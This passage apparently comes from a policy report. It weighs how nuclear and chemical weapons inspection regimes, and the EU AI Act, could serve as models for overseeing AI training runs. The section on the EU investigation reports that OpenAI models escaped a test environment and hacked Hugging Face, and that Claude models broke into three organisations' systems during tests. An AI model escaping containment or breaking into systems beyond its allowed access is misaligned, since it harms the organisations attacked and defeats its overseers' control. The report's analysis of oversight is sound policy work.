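Krawec examines 24 of the Agency's tools and asks whether each has an equivalent for AI, how hard that equivalent would be to build, who would have to agree to it, and how soon it could start. She discusses three of the tools in detail. She takes no side on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

Her most promising candidate is the Agency's database of public information. Twice a day, software collects news, company announcements, scientific articles and social media posts, and labels them by country and facility. Analysts then spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the results. An AI version could track model releases, patents and chip shipments. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or developer.

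She rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. Some countries tell the Agency more than they have to, for example about exports of uranium ore, and AI developers already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks. These cards could also include summaries of compute use or the results of attempts to make a model misbehave. She gives the third tool, a compulsory and confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, a low feasibility rating because no existing authority could demand it.

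The easiest tools to copy are therefore those the Agency uses only to supplement its accounts. A public database might reveal a new data centre, but it would rarely show what its owner was training there. Developers with something to hide are the least likely to report voluntarily. The compulsory inventory is closest to the core of safeguards, but it first needs a treaty or national laws.

If an operator removes plutonium for a bomb, inspectors will find less of it at the next count. But a developer could use 150,000 declared chips for a secret training run, and inspectors with a perfect hardware inventory would still find every chip in place afterwards. The accounts would therefore have to cover how long the chips spent on each job. Cameras, seals and satellite images would still be useful, since they can show whether anyone has moved the chips or added a building.

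### The argument over the nuclear analogy

Critics of the analogy often start by arguing that AI training is harder to detect than nuclear material. Plutonium and uranium give off radiation, and inspectors could still find the particles in Iran after years of secrecy. Software leaves no such traces. Supporters reply that inspectors should look for the chips, much as they look for fissile material today, and Hatz describes several proposals for doing this. The reply is convincing for the largest runs. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 150,000 chips would draw about 210 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity company or a satellite. The reply becomes less convincing as algorithms improve and smaller clusters can do the same work. Inspectors also cannot tell from a high electricity bill whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

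AI also has far more uses than nuclear weapons, and private companies do most of the leading work, but neither fact rules out inspections. Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, and private companies run many reactors. The Agency deals with their governments, which require the companies to keep accounts and admit inspectors. Belfield's proposed AI agency would work through national regulators in the same way. However, a training log might reveal much more commercially valuable information than a fuel factory's accounts do. Hatz cites Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing more complex technology required a high degree of trust because it risked exposing secrets.

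The agency's slowness is a more serious objection. The Board took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to approve the Additional Protocol, and 28 years later a quarter of the countries with safeguards agreements still did not have one in force. A monthly check, like the one for highly enriched uranium, would give inspectors about three chances to notice a training run that lasted 100 days. That might be enough to detect the run, but detection would not help if the Board then took five years to decide that the developer's country had broken the rules. An AI treaty would therefore have to let someone halt a run while the dispute continued.

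Hatz answers the critics differently, arguing that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because it gives people concepts for thinking about rivalry, shows them which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. If a nuclear policy would not work for AI, that is also worth knowing. This is a good defence of studying the IAEA, but it doesn't show that anyone should copy the agency.

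One of the failures she discusses is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to give an international body control over all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she reviews, conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. On this view, an AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like. China would probably see a treaty that froze the current ranking of AI developers much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

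Weak enforcement is the hardest objection to answer. Supporters can point out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, and that the threat of discovery probably helped keep the number low. American security guarantees also helped, so the result cannot be credited to the Agency alone. The sanctions on Iran before 2015 show that a referral can have consequences when the permanent members of the Security Council agree.

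An AI agency that copied the IAEA's enforcement process would depend on the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto a resolution against its own companies. The largest AI developers are based in those two countries, so the agency could act against almost every country except the two it most needed to restrain. Iran, by contrast, has no veto and needed Russia or China to protect it from new sanctions.

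## The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. It sends inspectors to many of the thousands of companies that make chemicals someone could turn into a weapon. In one respect it is closer to an AI overseer than the IAEA is, because it inspects a large private industry whose ordinary products can be misused, whereas few companies handle plutonium. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) call on governments to manage AI as they have managed earlier global risks. Üzümcü led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018.

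### Banned purposes and listed chemicals

Under the Convention, any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention" (reprinted by ASSET, a European research project). The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack, and the type and quantity of the chemical must fit the purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Chlorine, for example, is legal for treating water but counts as a chemical weapon if a helicopter drops it on a hospital.

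The criterion also covers unlisted chemicals. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not then on the Convention's lists, but the attack still violated the Convention. Member states added Novichoks the following year, the first change to the lists.

Inspectors cannot see intentions, so they need the lists to decide where to look. The Convention sorts chemicals into three "schedules", according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. The amounts below are per year:

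| Category | Example | Declare above | Open to inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 g, or any amount for protective research | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2A* | BZ, an incapacitating drug | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2A | Amiton, a former pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
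| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, notes that the inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds. Producers between the two thresholds therefore have to declare their activity but are not inspected.

An AI treaty could likewise forbid anyone to train a model for certain purposes, however small the run, and use compute thresholds only to decide who must file declarations and admit inspectors. The thresholds could also be lower for more dangerous kinds of training. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports on most models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

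The general purpose criterion would be harder to copy, because it depends on intent. A factory is unlikely to make sarin by accident, but a developer may set out to build a coding assistant and end up with a model that can hack into banks' computer systems. A ban on harmful purposes would not cover that developer, so an AI treaty would also need rules about what a finished model can do.

### A routine inspection

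Each member state has a national authority that collects figures from companies and sends them to the OPCW. In Britain, universities and government bodies also supply figures, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Figures for the past year are due within 90 days of the year's end. States must also announce planned work with Schedule 1 chemicals at least 90 days before the year begins, and planned work at Schedule 2 and 3 plants at least 60 days before.

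Of the 90 states that had activities to declare for 2024, 21 missed the deadline, and Kuwait was almost a year late (OPCW, *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025*, 2026). A delay of a few months matters little for a factory that makes the same product every year, but for AI even a punctual annual report might come too late, because a developer could finish a 100-day training run in May and release the model long before the report was due. The OPCW's advance declarations would therefore be a better basis for AI reporting.

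The OPCW then chooses sites with an algorithm that takes into account the risk suggested by the declaration and the time since the last visit. According to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, British Schedule 1 sites are inspected every two to three years on average, and Schedule 2 sites every three to four. Inspectors announce a Schedule 1 visit at least 24 hours before they land in the country. Schedule 2 plants get at least 48 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the site, and other plants get at least 120 hours.

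A team usually has two to four inspectors, who travel on United Nations passports. The British government must accept each inspector before they can work in the country. An AI treaty with this rule would let the United States refuse Chinese inspectors, and China refuse American ones. That might make both countries more willing to join, but each would then have to trust inspectors from third countries to check its rival.

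At the plant, the company gives a briefing of up to three hours. The inspectors then visit production lines, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment areas. They also look at first-aid rooms, probably because an unusual stock of antidotes could reveal work with something more dangerous than the declared product. Afterwards they compare the declaration with sales invoices, delivery notes and production records, going back three years for a Schedule 2 plant.

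The main check at plants with listed chemicals is a mass balance, which works like the IAEA's material balance. If a plant's records show that it should have 3.5 tonnes of thiodiglycol left and inspectors find only 2.5, the company has to explain where the other tonne went.

Inspectors occasionally take samples too, mostly at Schedule 2 plants. The company's staff fill the containers while the inspectors watch. The analysis normally happens at the plant or nearby, and samples go to a laboratory abroad only if there is no alternative.

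Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors write a preliminary report, which the company can read and correct. The final version usually follows within two weeks. Minor errors, such as an outdated company name, lead to a request for better information next time. An undeclared plant or a badly wrong figure counts as an "issue requiring further attention", and the national authority must send a corrected declaration. The most serious finding, an "uncertainty", means that inspectors could not confirm that the plant was clean because it lacked records or denied them access. In Britain, the company can then face prosecution.

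Britain receives about ten inspections a year. Worldwide, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections in 2019, the last year before the pandemic. About 70% were at plants in the table's last category, the least dangerous but by far the most numerous. Nearly 5,000 sites were open to inspection, so the average site could expect a visit about once every 20 years. If only five to ten companies train the largest models, an AI overseer could keep inspectors at each of them all year rather than ration its visits.

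### Protecting trade secrets

Chemical companies worried that inspectors would learn their recipes, and the Convention has a separate Confidentiality Annex to prevent this. Inspectors may ask only for information they need to check compliance, and the OPCW shows it only to staff who need it for their work. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. But under the Annex, the OPCW is not liable if an employee leaks a secret. Steelmakers had more protection under the ECSC because they could sue it for damages.

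During the visit, the company can use what the Convention calls managed access. A UK government guide lists several methods, such as covering equipment with sheets, logging off unrelated computers and limiting how many inspectors enter a sensitive area. The company can also lock most of its filing cabinets and let the inspectors choose one to open. It still has to prove that it is following the rules, and according to the guide, routine use of these methods will make inspectors suspicious. British officials check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives before leaving and are not taking any documents without permission.

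These methods would suit training logs fairly well. A developer could hide its data sources and the settings that reveal its techniques, but leave the dates, the number of chips and the hours they ran visible. Inspectors could then pick a week at random and read its full log. If it matched the edited version, they would have some reason to trust the rest of the edited log.

A model's weights, the file that contains its parameters, need stronger protection than the equipment in a chemical plant. An inspector can't rebuild a plant just from seeing its reactor, but anyone who copies the weights has the whole model. Inspectors should therefore never take the weights away. They could run their tests on the developer's computers and leave with only the results.

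The OPCW's analytical equipment can run in a "blinded" mode, which compares a sample with a database of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches. Inspectors learn whether a banned chemical is present without learning what else the company makes. This works because each chemical in the database produces a known pattern in the instrument. Nobody has a comparable list of patterns in a model's weights that indicate dangerous abilities, so AI inspectors would have to test the model at length, and the results could reveal a good deal about how the developer built it.

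### The possessor-pays rule

Member states fund the OPCW mainly through assessed contributions based on the UN scale. These contributions cover industry inspections, so companies do not pay the OPCW to be inspected. Inspections do take up company staff time, and British officials ask companies to provide lunch.

A state that owns chemical weapons must pay for destroying them and for the OPCW's checks on the destruction, according to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*. States had declared 72,304 tonnes of these weapons by August 2025, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). Most belonged to Russia and the United States, so those two states received most of the bills. The OPCW charged states after the inspections, and late payments contributed to a cash shortage around 2001 that forced it to cut inspections.

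This rule is useful to supporters of an AI levy because it makes the owner of something dangerous pay for its supervision, even though everyone benefits. As with the oil levy, nobody has to estimate the probability of a disaster. The cost of inspection would be small for an AI developer. If a permanent team of 20 inspectors cost $6 million a year, it would add less than 1% to the $720 million computing cost of the hypothetical training run.

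But the payer under this rule is a government that has promised to destroy its weapons. The bills stop when it finishes, which gives it a reason to hurry. An AI developer has a legal business that it intends to continue, so it resembles a chemical company much more than a state with a stockpile, and the Convention charges chemical companies nothing. The rule is therefore a precedent for recovering the cost of oversight from whoever creates an unusual danger, but not for taxing a legal industry or setting a levy above the cost of inspection.

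There is also a practical reason to bill AI developers for inspections but not chemical companies. Billing thousands of chemical plants for a visit every 20 years would hardly be worth the administrative work. A handful of AI developers under constant inspection would each cost the overseer far more, and they could easily afford to pay.

The rule also depends on the owner's ability to pay. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can make exceptions, and other countries paid for most of the work of removing and destroying Syria's weapons after 2013. A decision by OPCW (2025) refers to a new call for voluntary contributions for Syria. Fadel Abdulghany reports in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights* that the work there will need about €12.3 million in additional funding in 2027. An AI developer could also go bankrupt and leave behind a dangerous model that someone would still have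 to guard. Collecting the charge before training starts would reduce this problem.

### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. To find undeclared sites, any member state can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member state. The inspected country gets only 12 hours' notice, and the inspectors can work around the clock for up to 84 hours. The UK government says no state has requested a challenge inspection, although Britain and other countries have held practice exercises.

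Several features of the procedure discourage requests. A government that asks for a challenge inspection is publicly accusing another government, and it may have to reveal how its spies learned about the site. The Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members agree. If the Council decides the request was abusive, it can make the accuser pay some of the costs.

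The greatest deterrent to requesting a challenge inspection is probably the risk of finding nothing. The accused state can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they land, and it can use managed access once they enter. If it removes the evidence in time, it will receive a clean report and the accuser will look foolish. After the Salisbury attack, Britain blamed Russia but did not request a challenge inspection in Russia. Instead, it asked the OPCW to identify the poison from samples taken in England, which required no Russian cooperation.

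Challenge inspections may still deter some cheating, but the threat becomes less convincing with each decade that nobody requests one. For AI, 108 hours would be more than enough to delete a training log or move a model's weights to another country. The decision to inspect should also not depend on one government accusing another. An inspection would be a much smaller diplomatic event if an AI overseer's own staff could order surprise visits, as the European Commission did at a German steelworks in 1977.

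### Syria before the suspension

In August 2013, a suspected sarin attack killed more than 1,000 people in Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Syria then joined the Convention under American and Russian pressure and avoided Western air strikes, as The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) recounts. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation destroyed. Syria had admitted to weapons at 26 locations, but the OPCW came to suspect about 100 more, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

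The attacks continued. Investigators working jointly for the OPCW and the UN held Syrian forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate in the Security Council later that year. But no country has a veto in the OPCW, and in June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let its own staff identify the attackers.

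The new team published its first report in April 2020. It found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in one week of March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. In July 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the attacks, along with any others it still had, and to correct its original declaration. The OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) records that Syria did none of this.

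In April 2021, member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Syria could no longer vote, stand for election to the Council or hold office in the OPCW. The OPCW had never punished a member in this way before, and the vote came four years after the attacks on Ltamenah.

The OPCW found a way around the Russian veto, but the penalty it could impose on its own, suspending Syria's voting rights, was weak. Syria remained a member, and it did not open its suspected sites until its government fell. The Convention has a stronger sanction for states that never join. Since 2000, members have not been allowed to trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties, and American chemical companies supported joining in 1997 partly because they feared losing export markets. Suspending Syria's voting rights did not trigger this ban. Belfield's proposed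 restriction on chip imports would apply to any state without a certified regime, whether or not it was a member.

### Syria after the change of government

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. OPCW teams have visited declared and suspected sites since March 2025, taking samples and interviewing people who had worked on the weapons. A year later, OPCW (2026) described a full reassessment of the programme, including a complete inventory of sites, equipment and munitions. In May 2026, the OPCW announced that it had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. The next month Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to its declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

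These discoveries confirmed the OPCW's conclusion, drawn years earlier from gaps and contradictions in Assad's declarations, that something was missing. The inspectors had needed access to the sites to learn what it was. AI inspectors who found inconsistencies in a training log would probably also need site access to learn what was missing.

The OPCW restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, although Syria had not completed everything the Council had demanded, the condition set by the 2021 decision. Abdulghany writes that 19 of the 26 issues raised by OPCW staff were still unresolved at the end of June. Member states had made the restoration possible in November 2025 by letting the Council decide on the basis of progress so far. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) specifies that this does not set a precedent.

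Restoring the rights early rewarded a government that had inherited the problem and was helping to solve it, and inspections continue as before. A future violator may expect similar flexibility, but that risk seems acceptable here because the government that committed the violations no longer exists. Early restoration would be harder to justify for an AI developer that changed its chief executive but kept the same staff and models.

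In August 2026, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 chemical bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. In early November, its staff found what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. At the annual conference later that month, Syria asked for a timetable for finishing the work and ending the exceptional measures against it, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*. The OPCW can identify those responsible for attacks but cannot try them. Syria's foreign minister said in October that 18 suspects, including senior officers, were in custody and facing proceedings before a special Syrian court.

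## What the EU and the OECD already collect from AI developers

The European Commission's AI Office is the closest existing equivalent of an international overseer of AI training. Its powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in all 27 EU member states. The Office can demand records from any company that offers a large AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse. The Commission charges AI developers no levy, although it charges large online platforms for their supervision. The OECD also collects reports, but only from AI developers that volunteer.

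### Notification at 10²⁵ FLOP

The Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Computing for a run at this threshold would cost about $14 million at the prices assumed for the hypothetical run of 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

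*Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, developers should estimate their compute before the main training run starts. The estimate can be off by up to 30% and must include later stages of training and any compute used to generate training data. The hypothetical 100-day run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on its second day, so the developer would have to notify the Commission by about day 16 at the latest. This is much faster than reporting by chemical companies, which is annual.

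When a developer notifies the Commission of a model, it can argue that the model is exceptionally safe for its size, but the stricter rules apply if the Commission is not convinced. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the stricter category, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. According to a European Commission guide, the criteria include the model's test results, its number of users and the tools it can use. This power partly solves the problem that better algorithms create for a fixed threshold, but someone first has to notice the smaller model, because its developer has no duty to report it.

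The guidelines also cover companies that adapt someone else's model. A company generally takes on the original developer's duties only if its adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used in the original training. The small firm that adapted a published model in the earlier levy example would therefore not have to file anything.

### What developers send and what they keep

| Record | Who produces it | How the AI Office gets it |
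|---|---|---|
| Notification | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Automatically, within two weeks |
| Summary of training data | All developers of general-purpose models | Automatically, since they must publish it |
| Technical documentation | Most developers of general-purpose models | On request |
| Safety framework and model report | Developers of systemic-risk models that signed the Code of Practice | Automatically |
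| Serious incident reports | Developers of systemic-risk models | Automatically |
| Detailed training logs | Developers that choose to keep them | On request, if the Commission needs them to check compliance |

The technical documentation comes closest to a training log. The Act's annex on this documentation, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XI*, requires a developer to state the compute used, the training time and the model's energy consumption. The developer must also describe the data, including where it came from and how it was cleaned. For a systemic-risk model, the developer must also describe its testing methods and results.

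Article 53, as quoted in the online guide *EU AI Act*, requires developers to keep this documentation up to date and supply it on request. The AI Office therefore learns automatically that a model has crossed the threshold, but it may never see the rest unless it asks. Even then, it receives mostly totals, such as 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 100 days. The Office cannot verify these figures without the underlying records of which chips ran and when.

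In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, Pour Demain and other groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the letter.

There is also a temporary gap for older models, because developers that released a general-purpose model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply with the Act.

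### The safety and security report

The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, but it gives few details. The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to provide more. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers. The Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Developers that don't sign must still obey the law and show how they do so.

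Signatories write two main documents. The safety framework covers the whole company and sets out how the company will look for risks, which results would make a risk unacceptable, and who is responsible. The model report applies this framework to one model. In it, the developer describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and any outside evaluations, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The risks include help with chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, loss of control over the model, hacking and harmful manipulation.

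This is the fullest risk documentation collected across a group of countries by any authority that can fine developers. It arrives late for an overseer of training, though, because the model report is normally due when the developer releases the model. The AI Office could receive notice of the hypothetical run in its first weeks and then receive nothing more until training had finished. If the developer kept the model for its own use, it might never have to submit a model report.

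The deadlines for serious incidents are shorter. Under the Code, a developer has two days to make a first report if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of the model's weights, and 10 days for a death. For other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, it has 15 days. While the case remains open, the developer sends updates at least every four weeks.

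The AI Office can also get information from whistleblowers and from companies that build products on another firm's model. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a tool that lets whistleblowers file reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously. The companies have a separate channel for complaints. A report from an engineer who knows that the declared compute is false could be more useful to the Office than another form from the developer.

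### From a question to a recall

The Commission prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. If these are not enough, it can request information under *Article 91* (European Commission). The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. It can cover the documents developers must keep and anything else the Commission needs to check compliance.

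The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, it first consults a board of member states' representatives. It can then ask for the source code or for access through the interface that programs use to query the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the tests. Neither article mentions visits to a data centre, so the Office may be unable to count the chips that trained the model.

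Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These orders would work best for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off for European users. If the developer has published the weights, a recall cannot remove the copies people have already downloaded.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* allows them for intentional or negligent breaches, including failure to answer a request or provide access to a model. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. One with no sales could still owe €15 million, whereas the coal and steel formula would have set its fine at zero. Using the previous year's turnover lowers the maximum fine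 for companies that grow quickly. If a developer's sales rose from €5 billion to €20 billion, the maximum in the second year would be €150 million.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the company a chance to respond. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a company takes some risk when it appeals.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to make them, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a founder of Prighter, which represents AI companies in Europe. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information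 requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

In some requests, the Commission asked leading developers how they secure their models, use independent evaluators and monitor a model after release. It did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said it had skipped some developers because it had already talked to them closely in recent months. The Commission sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. Publishing the summary is one of the Act's simplest duties, and these companies had gone up to a year without doing it.

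The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could suggest that an answer was optional. According to Mondaq, companies can ignore a "simple" request under a separate part of the Act that covers AI systems, though they risk a fine for a misleading answer. But under Article 91, the developer of a general-purpose model "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. No court has yet ruled on a refusal.

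### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. On 11 September a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of a model recall, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

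In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, and it followed up on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

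A serious weakness of any system based on self-reporting is that an AI developer might send an honest but incomplete report because nobody had read the records of what thousands of agents did during training. By contrast, a steelmaker that hid its output at least knew how much it had made. To be useful, a reporting duty would also have to require developers to monitor their training closely enough to find incidents.

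OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission itself said only that it was assessing the replies. It had not fined an AI developer under the Act or ordered one to withdraw a model.

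If the Commission opens a case in December, about five months will have passed since the hack, and it will still have to establish what happened and hear the companies. That is quick by the standards of the IAEA's Board but longer than the hypothetical run.

### Whether the Act covers training

OpenAI and Anthropic could contest the case by arguing that the incidents happened during tests, since the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers a model that escapes, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Four members of the European Parliament have warned that the exemption leaves Europeans unprotected.

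The Commission rejects this reading. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* conceded that the Commission would not apply the Act during tests, but said it would once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The Commission can also point to Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to address risks from the models' development as well as their sale or use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the hacks as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

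Article 55 gives the Commission a plausible argument that it has power over the escape of a model already on the market, because the model's developer clearly has duties under the Act. The argument is weaker for a new model that its developer has never released. Even if the argument succeeds, the Commission will have power only over an escape that has already affected Europe, which is much less than the power to supervise training. An international overseer would need authority over a training run from the day it started, whether or not anyone planned to sell the model, and the treaty would have to grant that authority explicitly.

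Foreign governments can also block the EU's access to AI models. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, the EU had to wait months to test Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, after American export control orders. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Commission can fine a company for denying access, but it cannot overrule a foreign government that forbids access. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, so a fine could lead to a trade dispute.

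The AI Office is small for this work. It had about 125 employees in October, according to The New Indian Express. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* put the total at 140 in June, including 40 people who worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The High Authority had about twice as many staff when it began its levy as the AI Office has now.

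### The fee on large online platforms

The money for more staff could come from the companies under supervision, as it does for social media. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay the Commission an annual supervisory fee. The Commission estimates what their supervision will cost and divides the sum by number of users:

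fee before the cap = total cost × the service's EU users ÷ the EU users of all the large services

No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net profit from the previous year. If this cap reduces what one provider owes, the others cover the shortfall, up to their own caps.

Suppose that supervision costs €60 million. Company A has 200 million users, and companies B and C have 100 million each, so their shares are €30 million, €15 million and €15 million. Suppose also that A made a profit of €40 billion, B made a loss, and C made a profit of €100 billion. A's fee is then capped at €20 million, and B pays nothing. C's cap is €50 million, so it has to pay the remaining €40 million, which is two-thirds of the total, although it has only a quarter of the users.

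Meta objected to this feature of the fee when it sued the Commission in 2024, because some platforms with many users had paid nothing. The Commission had charged Meta about €11 million for 2023, or roughly 0.05% of its profit the year before. TikTok sued as well.

On 10 September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled both companies' fees for a different reason. The Commission had divided the bill using a common method for counting users, which it set out in its decisions on individual companies. The Court held that this method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The judges did not dispute that platforms could owe a fee, and they left the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct its mistake.

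An AI levy could fail in the same way. "Training compute" is harder to define than it seems, because the definition must settle whether to count failed runs, small experiments and the compute used to generate data. Each of these choices could change a developer's bill by millions. The treaty should therefore specify who adopts the counting method and how, because a court might otherwise cancel the first year's bills.

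The AI Act contains no comparable fee, and the Commission does not appear to have proposed one. The amendments it proposed in November 2025 would charge companies that need the Commission to assess certain high-risk AI products before sale, but those charges would pay for the assessments, not for the supervision of large models.

A supervisory fee on training would be low. If each of the AI Office's 125 employees cost €150,000 a year, the fee would need to raise about €19 million. Spread over the 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year assumed in an earlier example, that is about €9,400 per 10²⁴ FLOP. The hypothetical run would owe about €4.9 million, less than 1% of its computing cost. The fee would have to omit the DSA's cap, however, because under it OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which Ramzanali describes as still unprofitable, would pay nothing.

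### The OECD's voluntary reports

The OECD's reporting framework grew out of the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began under Japan's presidency in 2023. The G7 agreed on a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing models before release and sharing information about incidents. In February 2025 the OECD opened a questionnaire in which organisations could explain how they follow the code.

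The OECD published the first answers that April. About 20 organisations took part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies such as NTT and NEC. Some of the others were small firms that do not train frontier models. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers did not take part.

The questionnaire's seven parts cover how an organisation identifies risks; how it manages them and protects its systems; what it publishes; how it governs itself and handles incidents; how it marks AI-generated content; what safety research it funds; and how its work benefits society. Organisations mostly answer in their own words about their general practices. An organisation might write that it hires outside experts to attack its models before release, without naming the experts, the model or the results. Organisations do not have to state the compute or dates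 of a training run, so the answers cannot serve as a register of runs or a basis for a levy.

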